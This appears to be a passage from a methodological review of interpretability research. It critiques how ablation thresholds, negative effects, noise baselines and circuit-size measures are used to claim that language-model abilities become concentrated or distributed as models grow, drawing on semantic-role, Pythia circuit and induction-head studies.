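The 80% threshold is a convention. A threshold of 100% would include every component with a positive effect, however small, and a threshold of 50% can leave out much of what the ability depends on, but the method gives no reason to prefer any particular value in between. Changing the threshold can change how the two example models compare.

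| Threshold | Count in A | Count in B | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 25% | 19% |
| 90% | 3 | 5 | 37.5% | 31% |
| 95% | 4 | 6 | 50% | 37.5% |

The counts are equal at a threshold of 70%, and the shares are equal at 50%. A study that reports one threshold should therefore show that its conclusion holds at others, or report the whole curve.

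The count is also sensitive to small errors near the threshold. Model A's top two components reach exactly 80%. If the second effect were 5.9 instead of 6, they would fall just short, and the count would rise from two to three and the share from 25% to 37.5%. The effective number would fall only from 2.82 to 2.81. Linear interpolation between the points of the cumulative curve, to find where it crosses 80%, removes most of this sensitivity. It gives a fractional count, which is easier to compare, though harder to picture.

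### Negative effects

The formulas assume that no effect is negative, but ablation often improves a score. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, more than 5% of the random sets of five heads had a negative average effect. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed a randomly chosen head from a middle layer as a control, and in several cases the score improved. A researcher can drop the negative effects, take their absolute values or leave them in.

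If two of Model A's idle components instead had effects of −2 and −6, the list of effects would be 10, 6, 2, 1, 1, 0, −2 and −6.

The same measurements can give different counts, depending on how we treat negative effects. If we drop them, the total is still 20 and the count is still two. If we use absolute values, the total is 28 and the threshold is 22.4. The three largest values add up to only 22, so the count is four. If we keep the signs, the total is 12 and the threshold is 9.6. The first component passes that alone, so the count is one.

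Keeping the signs also breaks the other measures. The cumulative curve climbs to 167% before falling back to 100%, and the effective number is 144/182, or 0.8, which would mean the ability depends on less than one component. If the helpful and harmful effects cancel completely, the total is zero and the share is undefined.

Huang's average for random heads implies that the signed effects of all 144 heads add up to about 4.2 nats. The five selected heads account for 2.06 nats, or roughly half. But the total includes the negative effects of harmful heads. Without those, it would be larger and the five heads would account for a smaller share.

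Whether to drop negative effects or take absolute values depends on the question. *MIB* points out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding components that help with a task, and finding every component that influences it in either direction. Dropping negative effects suits the first goal, and taking absolute values suits the second. Hurley and Rickard use magnitudes throughout, but they were studying signals, where a large negative value carries as much energy as a large positive one. An ability does not depend on the components that hinder it, so dropping negative effects is the better default for abilities. A study that does this should also report the sum of the dropped effects, because a large sum suggests that some components counteract others.

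The estimated effect of a connection can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a circuit-finding competition whose developers noticed this in some connections. They resampled the data repeatedly and discarded connections whose sign kept changing. They also selected a fixed proportion of connections from the top of the positive list and the rest by absolute value, and replaced greedy construction with an optimisation step. The combined method matched or slightly beat the strongest standard methods in many tests, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its error score was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for a standard method. The evidence for these selection rules is therefore mixed.

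### What noise looks like

A share is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. The reference values below, for models with many components, are original calculations from the definitions above, not published results.

| Profile of effects | Component share | Effective number divided by $N$ | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Absolute values of Gaussian noise | 50% | 64% | 0.41 |
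| Exponential distribution | 44% | 50% | 0.50 |

The value for noise follows from the shape of the Gaussian distribution. If every effect is a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we take absolute values, the share of the total that comes from values above $t$ is

$$e^{-t^2/2}$$

This equals 0.8 at $t = 0.668$, and 50.4% of the components lie above that point. An ablation study that measured only noise would therefore find that half of the components account for 80% of the total effect. If it dropped the negative values instead, it would exclude half of the components from the total, and about 25% of all $N$ would account for 80% of what remained, which would look like strong concentration.

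The exponential distribution, with many small effects and a few larger ones, is a useful comparison because it can arise without any special organisation in the model. Under this distribution, components with effects above $t$ times the mean account for 80% of the total effect when $(1+t)e^{-t} = 0.8$. This gives $t = 0.824$, and 44% of the components lie above it. A measured share of 45% is therefore not evidence that a few specialised components produce the capability, even though it is well below the 80% that equal effects would give.

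These values are higher in small models because the count rounds up to a whole component. With equal effects, the share is 100% at $N = 4$, 88% at $N = 8$ and 81% at $N = 16$, so a perfectly even profile would seem to become more concentrated as models grew. Noise has no equally simple formula at small $N$, but a researcher can simulate it in seconds by drawing many sets of $N$ random numbers and computing the share for each set.

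Noise can also create a trend in the opposite direction. Suppose that eight heads have a true effect of 5 points each, that all other heads have none, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The true count to 80% is seven in any model. With absolute values, however, each head with no true effect adds about 0.4 points to the total on average. The 136 such heads in GPT-2 small would add 54 points to the real 40, and the 1,192 in GPT-2 XL would add 476. The expected count would be about 56 in the smaller model and 586 in the larger, and the share would rise from 39% to 49%. Dropping the negative effects would reduce the counts to about 25 and 286, still far too high. All these figures would make the ability seem to spread out with size, although the same eight heads account for all of it.

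Using more prompts reduces the error. Splitting them in half, as Huang did, also removes much of the bias. The researcher uses one half to rank the components and pick out those with positive effects, and the other half to measure the sizes of those effects. The measured effects of the idle heads then average zero, because the chance errors that made them look positive in one half don't carry over to the other. With hundreds of idle heads, these errors still make the total uncertain, so the count needs an interval, which the researcher can get by resampling the prompts.

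### Three quantities called 80%

Papers use the figure of 80% for three different quantities. The component count is the number of components whose individual effects add up to 80% of the total. Venkatesh reports a removal count, "Heads-to-80%", the number of heads one must remove cumulatively before the model loses 80% of its performance.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) measure circuit size in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They rank a model's connections by the absolute value of a gradient estimate, keep the top ones, and replace the rest with values from an altered prompt. They look for the smallest number of connections, up to 5% of the total, that preserves at least 80% of the intact model's performance. They then report the number of attention heads and MLP layers in that circuit as its size.

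Two redundant components are enough to make these quantities differ. For example, a model might score 100 on some task, with 10 points from component C and 90 from components A and B together. Either A or B alone provides 89 of those 90 points, but removing both loses all 90. Removing C lowers the score by 10 points, and removing only A or only B lowers it by one, so the individual effects add up to 12. The table compares this model with one that needs both A and B to earn the 90 points.

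| | Individual effects of A, B and C | Component count | Removal count | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is nearly enough | 1, 1, 10 | 1 (C) | 3 (C, A and B) | 1 (A or B) |
| The model needs both A and B | 90, 90, 10 | 2 (A and B) | 1 (A or B) | 2 (A and B) |

In the redundant model, the component count and the circuit size are both one, but they refer to different components. C accounts for 83% of the sum of individual effects but is not in the circuit. The removal count is three because C ranks highest and is removed first, although removing only A and B would have been enough. When both A and B are necessary, the removal count is the smallest of the three counts instead of the largest.

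Senthil Kumar found a comparable gap in real models. He retrained models to concentrate a task on as few connections as possible and then removed those connections. For completing Python documentation, removing all of them together lowered median accuracy from 100% to zero. But in the largest circuit for that task, removing a single connection never lowered accuracy by as much as five points. He also removed each pair of connections in turn in 48 circuits, and every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the individual effects.

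None of the three quantities shows that 80% of the capability has been explained. The component count is based on 80% of a sum that may have little to do with the whole capability. In the redundant model, that sum is 12 points out of 100.

The removal count measures how easily an ability breaks, but the ability may break because the removal damaged something general, such as how the model processes its input. The loss can exceed 100%. When Venkatesh removed the top head of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one fell from 1.368 to −1.030, a loss of 175%.

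A circuit that keeps 80% of the score may still behave differently from the model. Suppose the intact model's logit for the right answer is 1 higher than its logit for the wrong answer on every prompt. If the circuit's difference is 1.6 on 60% of the prompts and -0.4 on the rest, its average is 0.8. The circuit passes the test but gets 40% of the answers wrong.

The measured circuit size can also be too large, because the search may miss a smaller circuit that works. Tigges and colleagues' search halves the range of possible sizes at each step, which is reliable only if performance rises steadily as connections are added. Adding connections with negative effects can lower it. For 19 of his smallest circuits, Senthil Kumar could test every subset of connections. Eleven had no smaller subset that worked, but in the worst case his method had kept 12 connections when three were enough.

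The percentage also depends on whether performance is measured from zero or from chance. Suppose a model answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Losing 80% of its raw accuracy would mean falling to 18%, which is worse than guessing, so a removal study might never reach that threshold. Losing 80% of its margin over chance would mean falling to 58%. A circuit that keeps 80% of the model's performance would have 72% accuracy by the raw measure and 82% by the margin. Researchers should use the margin, or state that they used raw accuracy.

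### Areas instead of a threshold

*MIB* avoids choosing a threshold by testing circuits of many sizes. It defines the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ as

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\mathcal{C})$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(\mathcal{N})$ is the score of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ takes care of the starting point. The benchmark then plots $f$ against $k$, the proportion of the model's connections in the circuit, and calculates two areas:

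$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any difference from the full model's performance, even an improvement. In practice, the benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and joins the points with straight lines.

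CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections can outperform the full model. Arad and colleagues list CPR values of 1.85 for GPT-2 small and 3.20 for Gemma-2 2B, both on indirect object identification, using a standard gradient method. CMD is easier to interpret, but its practical range is narrower than it looks. If the circuits recover nothing at any size up to half of the connections, interpolating linearly from there to the full model gives a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark.

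The benchmark also shows that measuring individual effects exactly does not always work well. Measuring the exact effect of every connection gave an excellent CMD of 0.02 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a gradient approximation scored 0.02. *MIB* suggests that the exact method did worse because it is so slow that it was run on fewer prompts, and perhaps also because connections interact.

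These areas were designed to compare search methods on the same model, and they are less useful for comparing concentration between models. Suppose faithfulness jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the circuit includes the necessary connections. CMD is then the proportion of connections needed. An ability that needs 1% of them scores 0.01 and one that needs 4% scores 0.04, so a fourfold difference in size changes the score by only 0.03. Plotting $k$ on a logarithmic scale would give small circuits more weight, but $k$ would still be a proportion, so adding idle connections to a model would still make the ability look more concentrated.

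## A worked case: semantic roles in models from 0.4 to 355 million parameters

Griffiths and Musolesi measured the component count to 80% in six models, the smallest with 2 blocks and the largest with 24. As model size increases, the number of components behind the tested ability rises, but they make up a smaller share of the model's components. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models organise the ability in a more distributed way.

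### The task and the models

The ability is working out who did what to whom. Linguists call the part each participant plays in an event its semantic role. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", the dog is the Agent, because it does the walking, and the park is the Location.

Griffiths and Musolesi used QA-SRL, a dataset that turns these roles into questions. The model reads a question such as "Who took a walk?" and then the sentence, and must mark where the answer starts and ends. Two small linear layers on top of the transformer, trained on the dataset's training examples, pick the two positions. The score is F1, which is high only if the marked words include most of the right answer and little else.

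QA-SRL does not label semantic roles, so Griffiths and Musolesi used another model to label them. A question counted as an Agent question if at least half of its answer overlapped with a phrase that this model had labelled as the Agent. The model has an F1 of 86.5% on a standard benchmark, so some questions probably have the wrong label.

Four of the six models were trained from scratch on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They share a design and a vocabulary but differ in depth (the number of blocks) and width (the length of the residual-stream vector). The other two are OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which were trained on a different and much larger body of web text. The parameter counts exclude embeddings for the custom models but include them for GPT-2. Without embeddings, GPT-2 Small has about 85 million parameters instead of 124 million, only one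 and a half times as many as the largest custom model.

The custom models learn something about roles from Wikipedia alone, so they have an ability that ablation could damage. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze the pretrained blocks and trained only the token embeddings and the two added layers on QA-SRL, F1 over all roles was 36.4% in the smallest model and 44.7% in the largest. With untrained blocks, the scores were 24.2% and 26.1% respectively.

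### The rising count and the falling share

To find the components behind the Agent role, Griffiths and Musolesi zero-ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer individually, with three random seeds, and measured the effect on F1 for Agent questions.

| Model | Blocks | Width | Components for 80% | Total components | "Concentration ratio" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Tiny (0.4M) | 2 | 128 | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
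| Custom Small (3.2M) | 4 | 256 | 4.7 | 8 | 58% |
| Custom Base (18.9M) | 6 | 512 | 6.3 | 12 | 53% |
| Custom Medium (57M) | 8 | 768 | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 12 | 768 | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 24 | 1,024 | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

The counts all end in .3 or .7 because each is the average of three whole numbers, one per seed. In Tiny, for example, the three counts might have been 2, 2 and 3.

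The last column gives the component share, which is the fraction of the layers that accounts for 80% of the effect. For GPT-2 Medium, it is 21.3 divided by 48, or 44%. The share falls from 58% to 44%.

Griffiths and Musolesi describe these results as a "concentrated-to-distributed transition". That description fits the number of layers behind 80% of the effect, since a researcher would have two or three to examine in Tiny and about 21 in GPT-2 Medium. But these layers make up a smaller share of the larger model, so the effect has become more concentrated relative to model size. Griffiths and Musolesi list both the rising count and the falling ratio without mentioning this conflict.

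From Tiny to GPT-2 Medium, the number of layers $N$ grows 12-fold and the count grows about 9-fold, which gives roughly

$$K_{80} \propto N^{0.9}$$

The measured exponent is close to 1, so models of different sizes need roughly the same share of their layers, and the count rises mainly because larger models have more layers. An exponent of 0 would mean that every model needs the same number of layers.

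### Comparison with equal effects and with noise

Even the modest fall in the share may not reflect any change in how the models work, because rounding up to whole components inflates the share most in small models. The table below compares the measured counts with those from two artificial profiles. In one, every layer has the same effect. In the other, the effects are Gaussian noise and the count uses their absolute values. The counts for both profiles are original calculations, and those for noise are accurate to about 0.1.

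| Model | Measured count | Count if all effects are equal | Average count for noise | Measured count divided by equal-effects count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Tiny | 2.3 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.58 |
| Custom Small | 4.7 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.67 |
| Custom Base | 6.3 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.63 |
| Custom Medium | 7.3 | 13 | 8.8 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11.3 | 20 | 12.8 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21.3 | 39 | 24.9 | 0.55 |

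Relative to the equal-effects count, the measured count rises from Tiny to Small and then falls to about its Tiny level. The equal-effects count grows roughly as $N^{0.92}$, so rounding accounts for most of the gap between the measured exponent and 1.

The measured counts are also close to those for pure noise, ranging from 83% to 99% of them. GPT-2 Medium's count is 3.6 components below the noise count, which would typically vary by about 1.6 between draws, so its profile is probably a little more uneven than noise. But counts this close to noise are poor evidence for a small group of specialised layers at any model size. Real effects of moderately unequal size would also give a share near 50%, so we can't tell from the table how much of the measured variation is real.

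This comparison assumes that Griffiths and Musolesi took absolute values, but they do not report how they handled negative effects. If they dropped negative effects, noise alone would give a share of only about 25% in a large model. Shares near 50% would then suggest that most layers really help with the task, and the ability would look widely distributed at every size. The count would still rise and the share fall as models grow.

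The share is also imprecise in the small models. If one seed of Tiny had needed one fewer component, the model's share would have been 50% instead of 58%, which would remove more than half of the fall in share across the table. The same change in GPT-2 Medium would move the share by 0.7 percentage points. Griffiths and Musolesi don't report how much these counts vary between seeds.

### Missing effect sizes and low scores

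The six models have 112 attention and MLP layers in total, but Griffiths and Musolesi do not publish any layer's effect on the Agent score. Without these effects, readers cannot recompute the count with another sign rule or threshold, or check whether the effects are larger than the measurement error.

They do report the largest effect of removing one layer for four other roles in the custom models, from a single seed. In Tiny, the largest losses were 17 points for Location, 18 for Manner, 14 for a mixed category that includes recipients and instruments, and 6 for Time. Averaged over the four roles, the largest loss is 14 points in Tiny, 12 in Small, 8 in Base and 7 in Medium. This decline in the larger models fits a rising count, but it would also occur if the total effect were the same in every model and spread equally across its layers.

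The intact Agent scores for the layer removals are also missing. In a separate experiment on neurons in the custom models, the intact models, from Tiny to Medium, scored 2.9%, 13.4%, 12.5% and 9.6% on Agent questions. These scores correspond to 3, 14, 13 and 10 right answers out of 104. If the layer removals started from the same scores, removing a layer of Tiny could reduce its number of right answers by at most three, and a ranking of its four layers would depend on one or two questions.

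However, the layer removals may have used a different evaluation. In the neuron experiment, the intact Tiny model scored zero on Location questions, so no ablation could have caused the 17-point drop reported for removing a layer. The low scores are also puzzling. Over all roles, Medium reached an F1 of 65.8% on the main validation set with full fine-tuning, but the intact Medium model scored 5.4% in the neuron experiment. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the difference to the use of a smaller subset of questions, but a smaller sample is unlikely to cause such a large drop. A stricter score that gives no credit for partly correct answers would explain some of the drop.

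It is also unclear whether Griffiths and Musolesi trained the custom models further after removing a layer. In the neuron experiments, they fine-tuned the custom models after removing neurons but did not fine-tune GPT-2. If they did the same with layers, the remaining layers of the custom models could have learned to do the removed layer's work, and the first four rows of the component table measure something different from the last two.

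### Depth, training and model family

In the custom models, width increases along with depth, so the table can't separate their effects. The number of weights in a layer also grows with the square of the width. A layer in GPT-2 Medium has about 64 times as many weights as one in Tiny, but each counts as one component. An ability might therefore occupy the same share of layers in two models while using a much smaller part of each layer in the wider one.

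The trend also combines two model families that differ in training text, vocabulary and amount of training. GPT-2 was trained on about 80 times as many tokens per parameter as the custom Medium model. The share falls from 58% to 46% within the custom models, and from 47% in GPT-2 Small to 44% in GPT-2 Medium. The count rises and the share falls within each family, but the GPT-2 trend is based on only two models, whose shares differ by three percentage points.

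Medium was also still improving when its training ended. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that further training can greatly change how many parts an ability depends on, even after the model has learned it. They studied subject-verb agreement, which requires a model to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number also had to move the preference at least halfway to what it was on that sentence.

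After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, ten versions of Pythia-410M already had a median accuracy of 96.9% and needed between 345 and 766 neurons. At the end of training, they needed between 6 and 255. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 555 to 31. If whole layers behave like these neurons, more training would lower Medium's count of 7.3. The share would then fall more steeply with model size, and the count would rise less.

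The ten versions of Pythia-410M differ only in their random seed. Even without two versions whose training had sudden setbacks, their final neuron counts range from 6 to 58, a range that also contains Pythia-1B's count of 31. Yao and colleagues counted neurons instead of layers, and layer counts may vary less. Even so, a trend based on one trained model per size could come from differences between training runs. Griffiths and Musolesi used three seeds, but they can't rule this out for GPT-2 because OpenAI released only one trained version of each size. Their seeds can vary only the layers added on top and how they learn.

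### Neurons selective for the Agent role

The neuron experiments provide separate and, in some ways, better evidence. Griffiths and Musolesi used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to look for directions in the MLP activations that distinguished the roles. From each such direction they took the five neurons with the largest weights, up to 20 neurons per layer. They then removed the neurons selective for one role and measured the change in the score for that role.

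For GPT-2 and the Pythia models, they trained the added layers first, removed the neurons, and tested again without further training. They repeated this with five seeds and also removed random neurons as a control. The table gives the change in the Agent score after removal, in percentage points. The ranges are standard deviations over seeds.

| Model | Agent neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
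|---|---|---|
| Custom Tiny | −2.9 | not tested |
| Custom Small | −1.9 | not tested |
| Custom Base | +1.9 | not tested |
| Custom Medium | +14.4 | not tested |
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

In all three families, removing the selected neurons does less damage as the models grow. Removing a few random neurons does little harm, so the selected neurons do matter for the Agent role in the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models. In the largest models, removing them has little or no effect.

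The limit of 20 neurons per layer might explain part of this. Twenty neurons are 3.9% of an MLP layer in Tiny and 0.65% in custom Medium, so the larger models lose a smaller fraction. But if the same limit applied to GPT-2, the fraction fell only from 0.65% to 0.49%, while the damage fell by a factor of about 12. The method may also be worse at finding the relevant neurons in larger models. In the custom models, the first two principal components of the final layer's activations explain 19.2% of the variance in Tiny and only 7.3% in Medium. Griffiths and Musolesi take this as another sign that representations become more distributed with size, but the percentage could also fall because a wider layer's activations can vary in more directions.

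They also claim that Agent neurons begin to interfere with the task in larger models, because removing them raised the scores of custom Base and Medium. The evidence for this is much weaker. Base answered only two more of the 104 questions correctly. Medium answered 15 more, which is a large gain, but it comes from a single fine-tuning run. Removing the neurons for any of the four tested roles also raised Medium's overall score, by 1.0 to 5.8 points. The intact Medium model scored lower overall than Small and Base, so it may have had a poor run, which would make every ablation look helpful. In Pythia-410M, with five seeds and controls, the gain is indistinguishable from zero.

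If a model is fine-tuned after the removal, such gains don't show that the removed neurons were harmful. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the half of a model's neurons that responded most selectively to place names, then retrained the model to recognise names of people, places and organisations. In DistilGPT2, F1 fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after pruning and rose to 0.507 after eight more epochs of training. Pruning random neurons did more damage at first, but F1 again ended slightly above where it had started.

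Unlike the effect of removing Agent neurons, the effect of removing Time neurons grew with model size in the GPT-2 family. The Time score fell by 0.5 points in GPT-2 Small and by 3.9 points in GPT-2 Medium. Griffiths and Musolesi describe Time neurons as consistently important across the custom models, but each loss there amounts to only one or two of 41 questions. The finding that the effect shrinks as models grow is well supported for Agent neurons but may not hold for semantic roles in general.

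The neuron results also measure something different from the component table. The Agent role could come to depend on more neurons within each MLP layer while still depending on the same share of layers. The results therefore support the claim that the ability becomes more distributed, but they don't resolve the conflict between the rising count of layers and their falling share.

### Semantic roles counted by heads and MLP layers

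Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) also studied semantic roles, using attention heads as units, in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*. They gave models pairs of prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the", where the first calls for a destination and the second for an instrument. They kept only pairs that the model completed correctly, which avoids the problem of low scores. To score the connections between components, they used EAP-IG, the gradient method with intermediate steps. They then kept the 200 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores at each head and MLP layer.

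The table shows how many components account for 80% of this total, as a range across roles. The last two columns come from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Components for 80% | Heads and MLP layers in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 10–12 | 30 | 33–40% |
| Pythia-410M | 16–19 | 408 | 4–5% |
| Pythia-1B | 14–16 | 144 | 10–11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14–17 | 528 | 3% |

From Pythia-14M to Pythia-410M, the count again rises and the share falls, this time very steeply. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer heads and layers, and its count is slightly lower. This weakly suggests that the count depends more on a model's number of components than on its number of parameters.

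However, the limit of 200 connections keeps the count low in every model. All the final circuits contained fewer than 40 components, so the method could not have found an ability that depends on hundreds of heads in a large model. The limit also leaves out a larger part of a large model than of a small one, which would lower the share even if the true profile had the same shape in both. Aljaafari and colleagues did not test the Agent role, and their scores are estimates rather than measured ablation effects, so their results can't confirm or correct the component table for Agent. They do show that, for semantic roles, the count can rise and the share can fall when the units are heads too, at least when the number of connections is fixed in advance.

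## How many components are enough to perform a task in larger models

Griffiths and Musolesi counted layers by the loss from removing each one. Another approach is to look for the smallest set of components that still performs the task when the rest of the model is corrupted, and see how the size of this set changes as models grow. In principle, spare components should not affect this count, because one of several interchangeable heads is enough, but search methods may keep some of the spares. A larger set can therefore mean either that the task needs more components or that the model has more copies of the same ones.

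### Circuit size and parameter count

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: naming the indirect object, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They ranked connections with EAP-IG, averaged each model's circuit size at 80% over its training checkpoints, and correlated the averages with model size.

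The Pythia family has six sizes in this range, so each correlation rests on at most six points. With $n$ points, the usual test of a correlation $r$ uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

For six points, $r$ must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-values below are original calculations.

| Task | Correlation with model size | p-value for six models |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | 0.90 | 0.01 |
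| Indirect object | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Only the correlation for the later-year task passes. All four correlations are positive, which is some further support, but they are not independent because they come from the same six models.

Details of the method may also have affected the correlations. Pythia-70M never learns the indirect-object task, yet its circuit is the smallest in Tigges and colleagues' graph for that task. The search also started with an upper limit of 5% of the model's connections, which is 66 connections in Pythia-70M and about 4,000 in Pythia-410M by the count in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. If the smallest model needed more connections than its limit allowed, its circuit would look too small and the correlation too strong.

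Across the six Pythia models, the number of heads has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of parameters, even though Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, each four times as wide as the 384 in Pythia-410M. A circuit that used a fixed share of the heads would therefore show the same correlation. So would a circuit of ten heads plus one for every hundred in the model, although its share would fall from 22% in Pythia-70M to 2% in Pythia-2.8B. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that the count rises, and they provide no evidence about how the share changes.

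The evidence that the models use a similar algorithm is stronger. For the indirect-object task, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step came from the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these types generally accounted for more than half of each step, and for over 70% of the last one. The models differed in small ways. Pythia-160M, for example, had no heads that detect duplicate names. Tigges and colleagues conclude that in larger models more heads share the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialised.

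### Circuit size and the number of heads

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* allows a more direct comparison. In its copying task, the prompt contains six random words, then ten others, then the first five of the original six again, and the model should produce the sixth. The search method, ACDC, drops a connection if replacing its signal with one from an altered prompt changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

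The main results use different thresholds for different models. A reviewer picked each threshold from a shortlist that the researchers had narrowed partly by expected circuit size, so the main circuit sizes are a poor basis for a trend. But the paper also gives sizes at neighbouring thresholds, and all five models have a result at 0.00063. The table lists these results, ordered by the number of heads.

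| Model | Heads | Possible connections | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 590 | 45% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 10,009 | 1,425 | 14% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 1,396 | 12% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80,581 | 2,073 | 2.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2.6% |

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads and almost the same circuit size, although Pythia-1.4B has more than three times as many parameters. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B also have similar numbers of heads and similar circuit sizes, despite a sixfold difference in parameters. Circuit size on this task seems to depend on how many heads a model has and hardly at all on how many parameters it has. Aljaafari and colleagues' counts for semantic roles are weak evidence of the same pattern.

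From Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M, the number of heads grows 8-fold, the circuit grows 3.5-fold, and the number of possible connections grows 61-fold. The circuit therefore grows in size but makes up a smaller share of the model, as in the component table for the Agent role. The share falls much more steeply here, partly because this circuit is measured in connections, and the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads.

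These figures come from one search per model, and the searches used fewer examples in larger models (256 in the two smallest, 64 in Pythia-1.4B). Pythia-70M is also a poor starting point for comparing sizes, since it gets only about 62% of these prompts right, while the others get at least 95%. The two matched pairs are more reliable because they don't include that model.

Repeated searches also show that many different circuits are enough to perform the task. When the researchers searched three times, each time with new random words of similar frequency, 68–73% of the connections in Pythia-70M's circuits appeared in all three circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% did, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts from the other searches as on its own. The circuits found in a larger model can therefore be fairly stable in size even when many of their connections differ.

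### The search method and the target

The growth in circuit size that Tigges and colleagues measured may partly come from EAP-IG, which scores each connection separately, so its top-ranked connections may not fit together into a working circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many connections as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy on the copying task in Pythia-70M, three times as many in Pythia-410M and five times as many in Pythia-1.4B. If the same happened on the four simpler tasks, circuits would seem to grow with model size even if the smallest sufficient set did not.

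The choice of an 80% target also affects the result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a normally trained model with one that had adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes. Both have 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. On the indirect-object task, the normally trained model had the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, and the two circuits were the same size at 80%. At 95%, the normally trained model needed 16,000 connections and the other needed 2,000. A study that used only the 80% target would have reported no difference. The same could happen in a comparison across model sizes, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) is right to recommend choosing a series of circuit sizes in advance and testing all of them.

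Training can also greatly change circuit size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. At a similar prediction loss, their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models. Making these sparse models wider, with the same number of layers, improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, so a larger model does not necessarily have larger circuits.

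### Induction circuits of 3 to 11 heads

Some researchers identify a circuit by what its heads attend to. For example, when "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, an induction head attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) looked for induction heads in models ranging from one with 124 million parameters to OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token.

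Xu ran the models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the right position, compared with attention spread evenly over the text. Xu defined the induction circuit as the heads that gave that position at least 50 times the even share. Xu then zeroed those heads and, as a matched control, the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads | Induction heads | Share | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without induction heads | Accuracy without random heads |
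|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 144 | 3–6 | 2–4% | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo-1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

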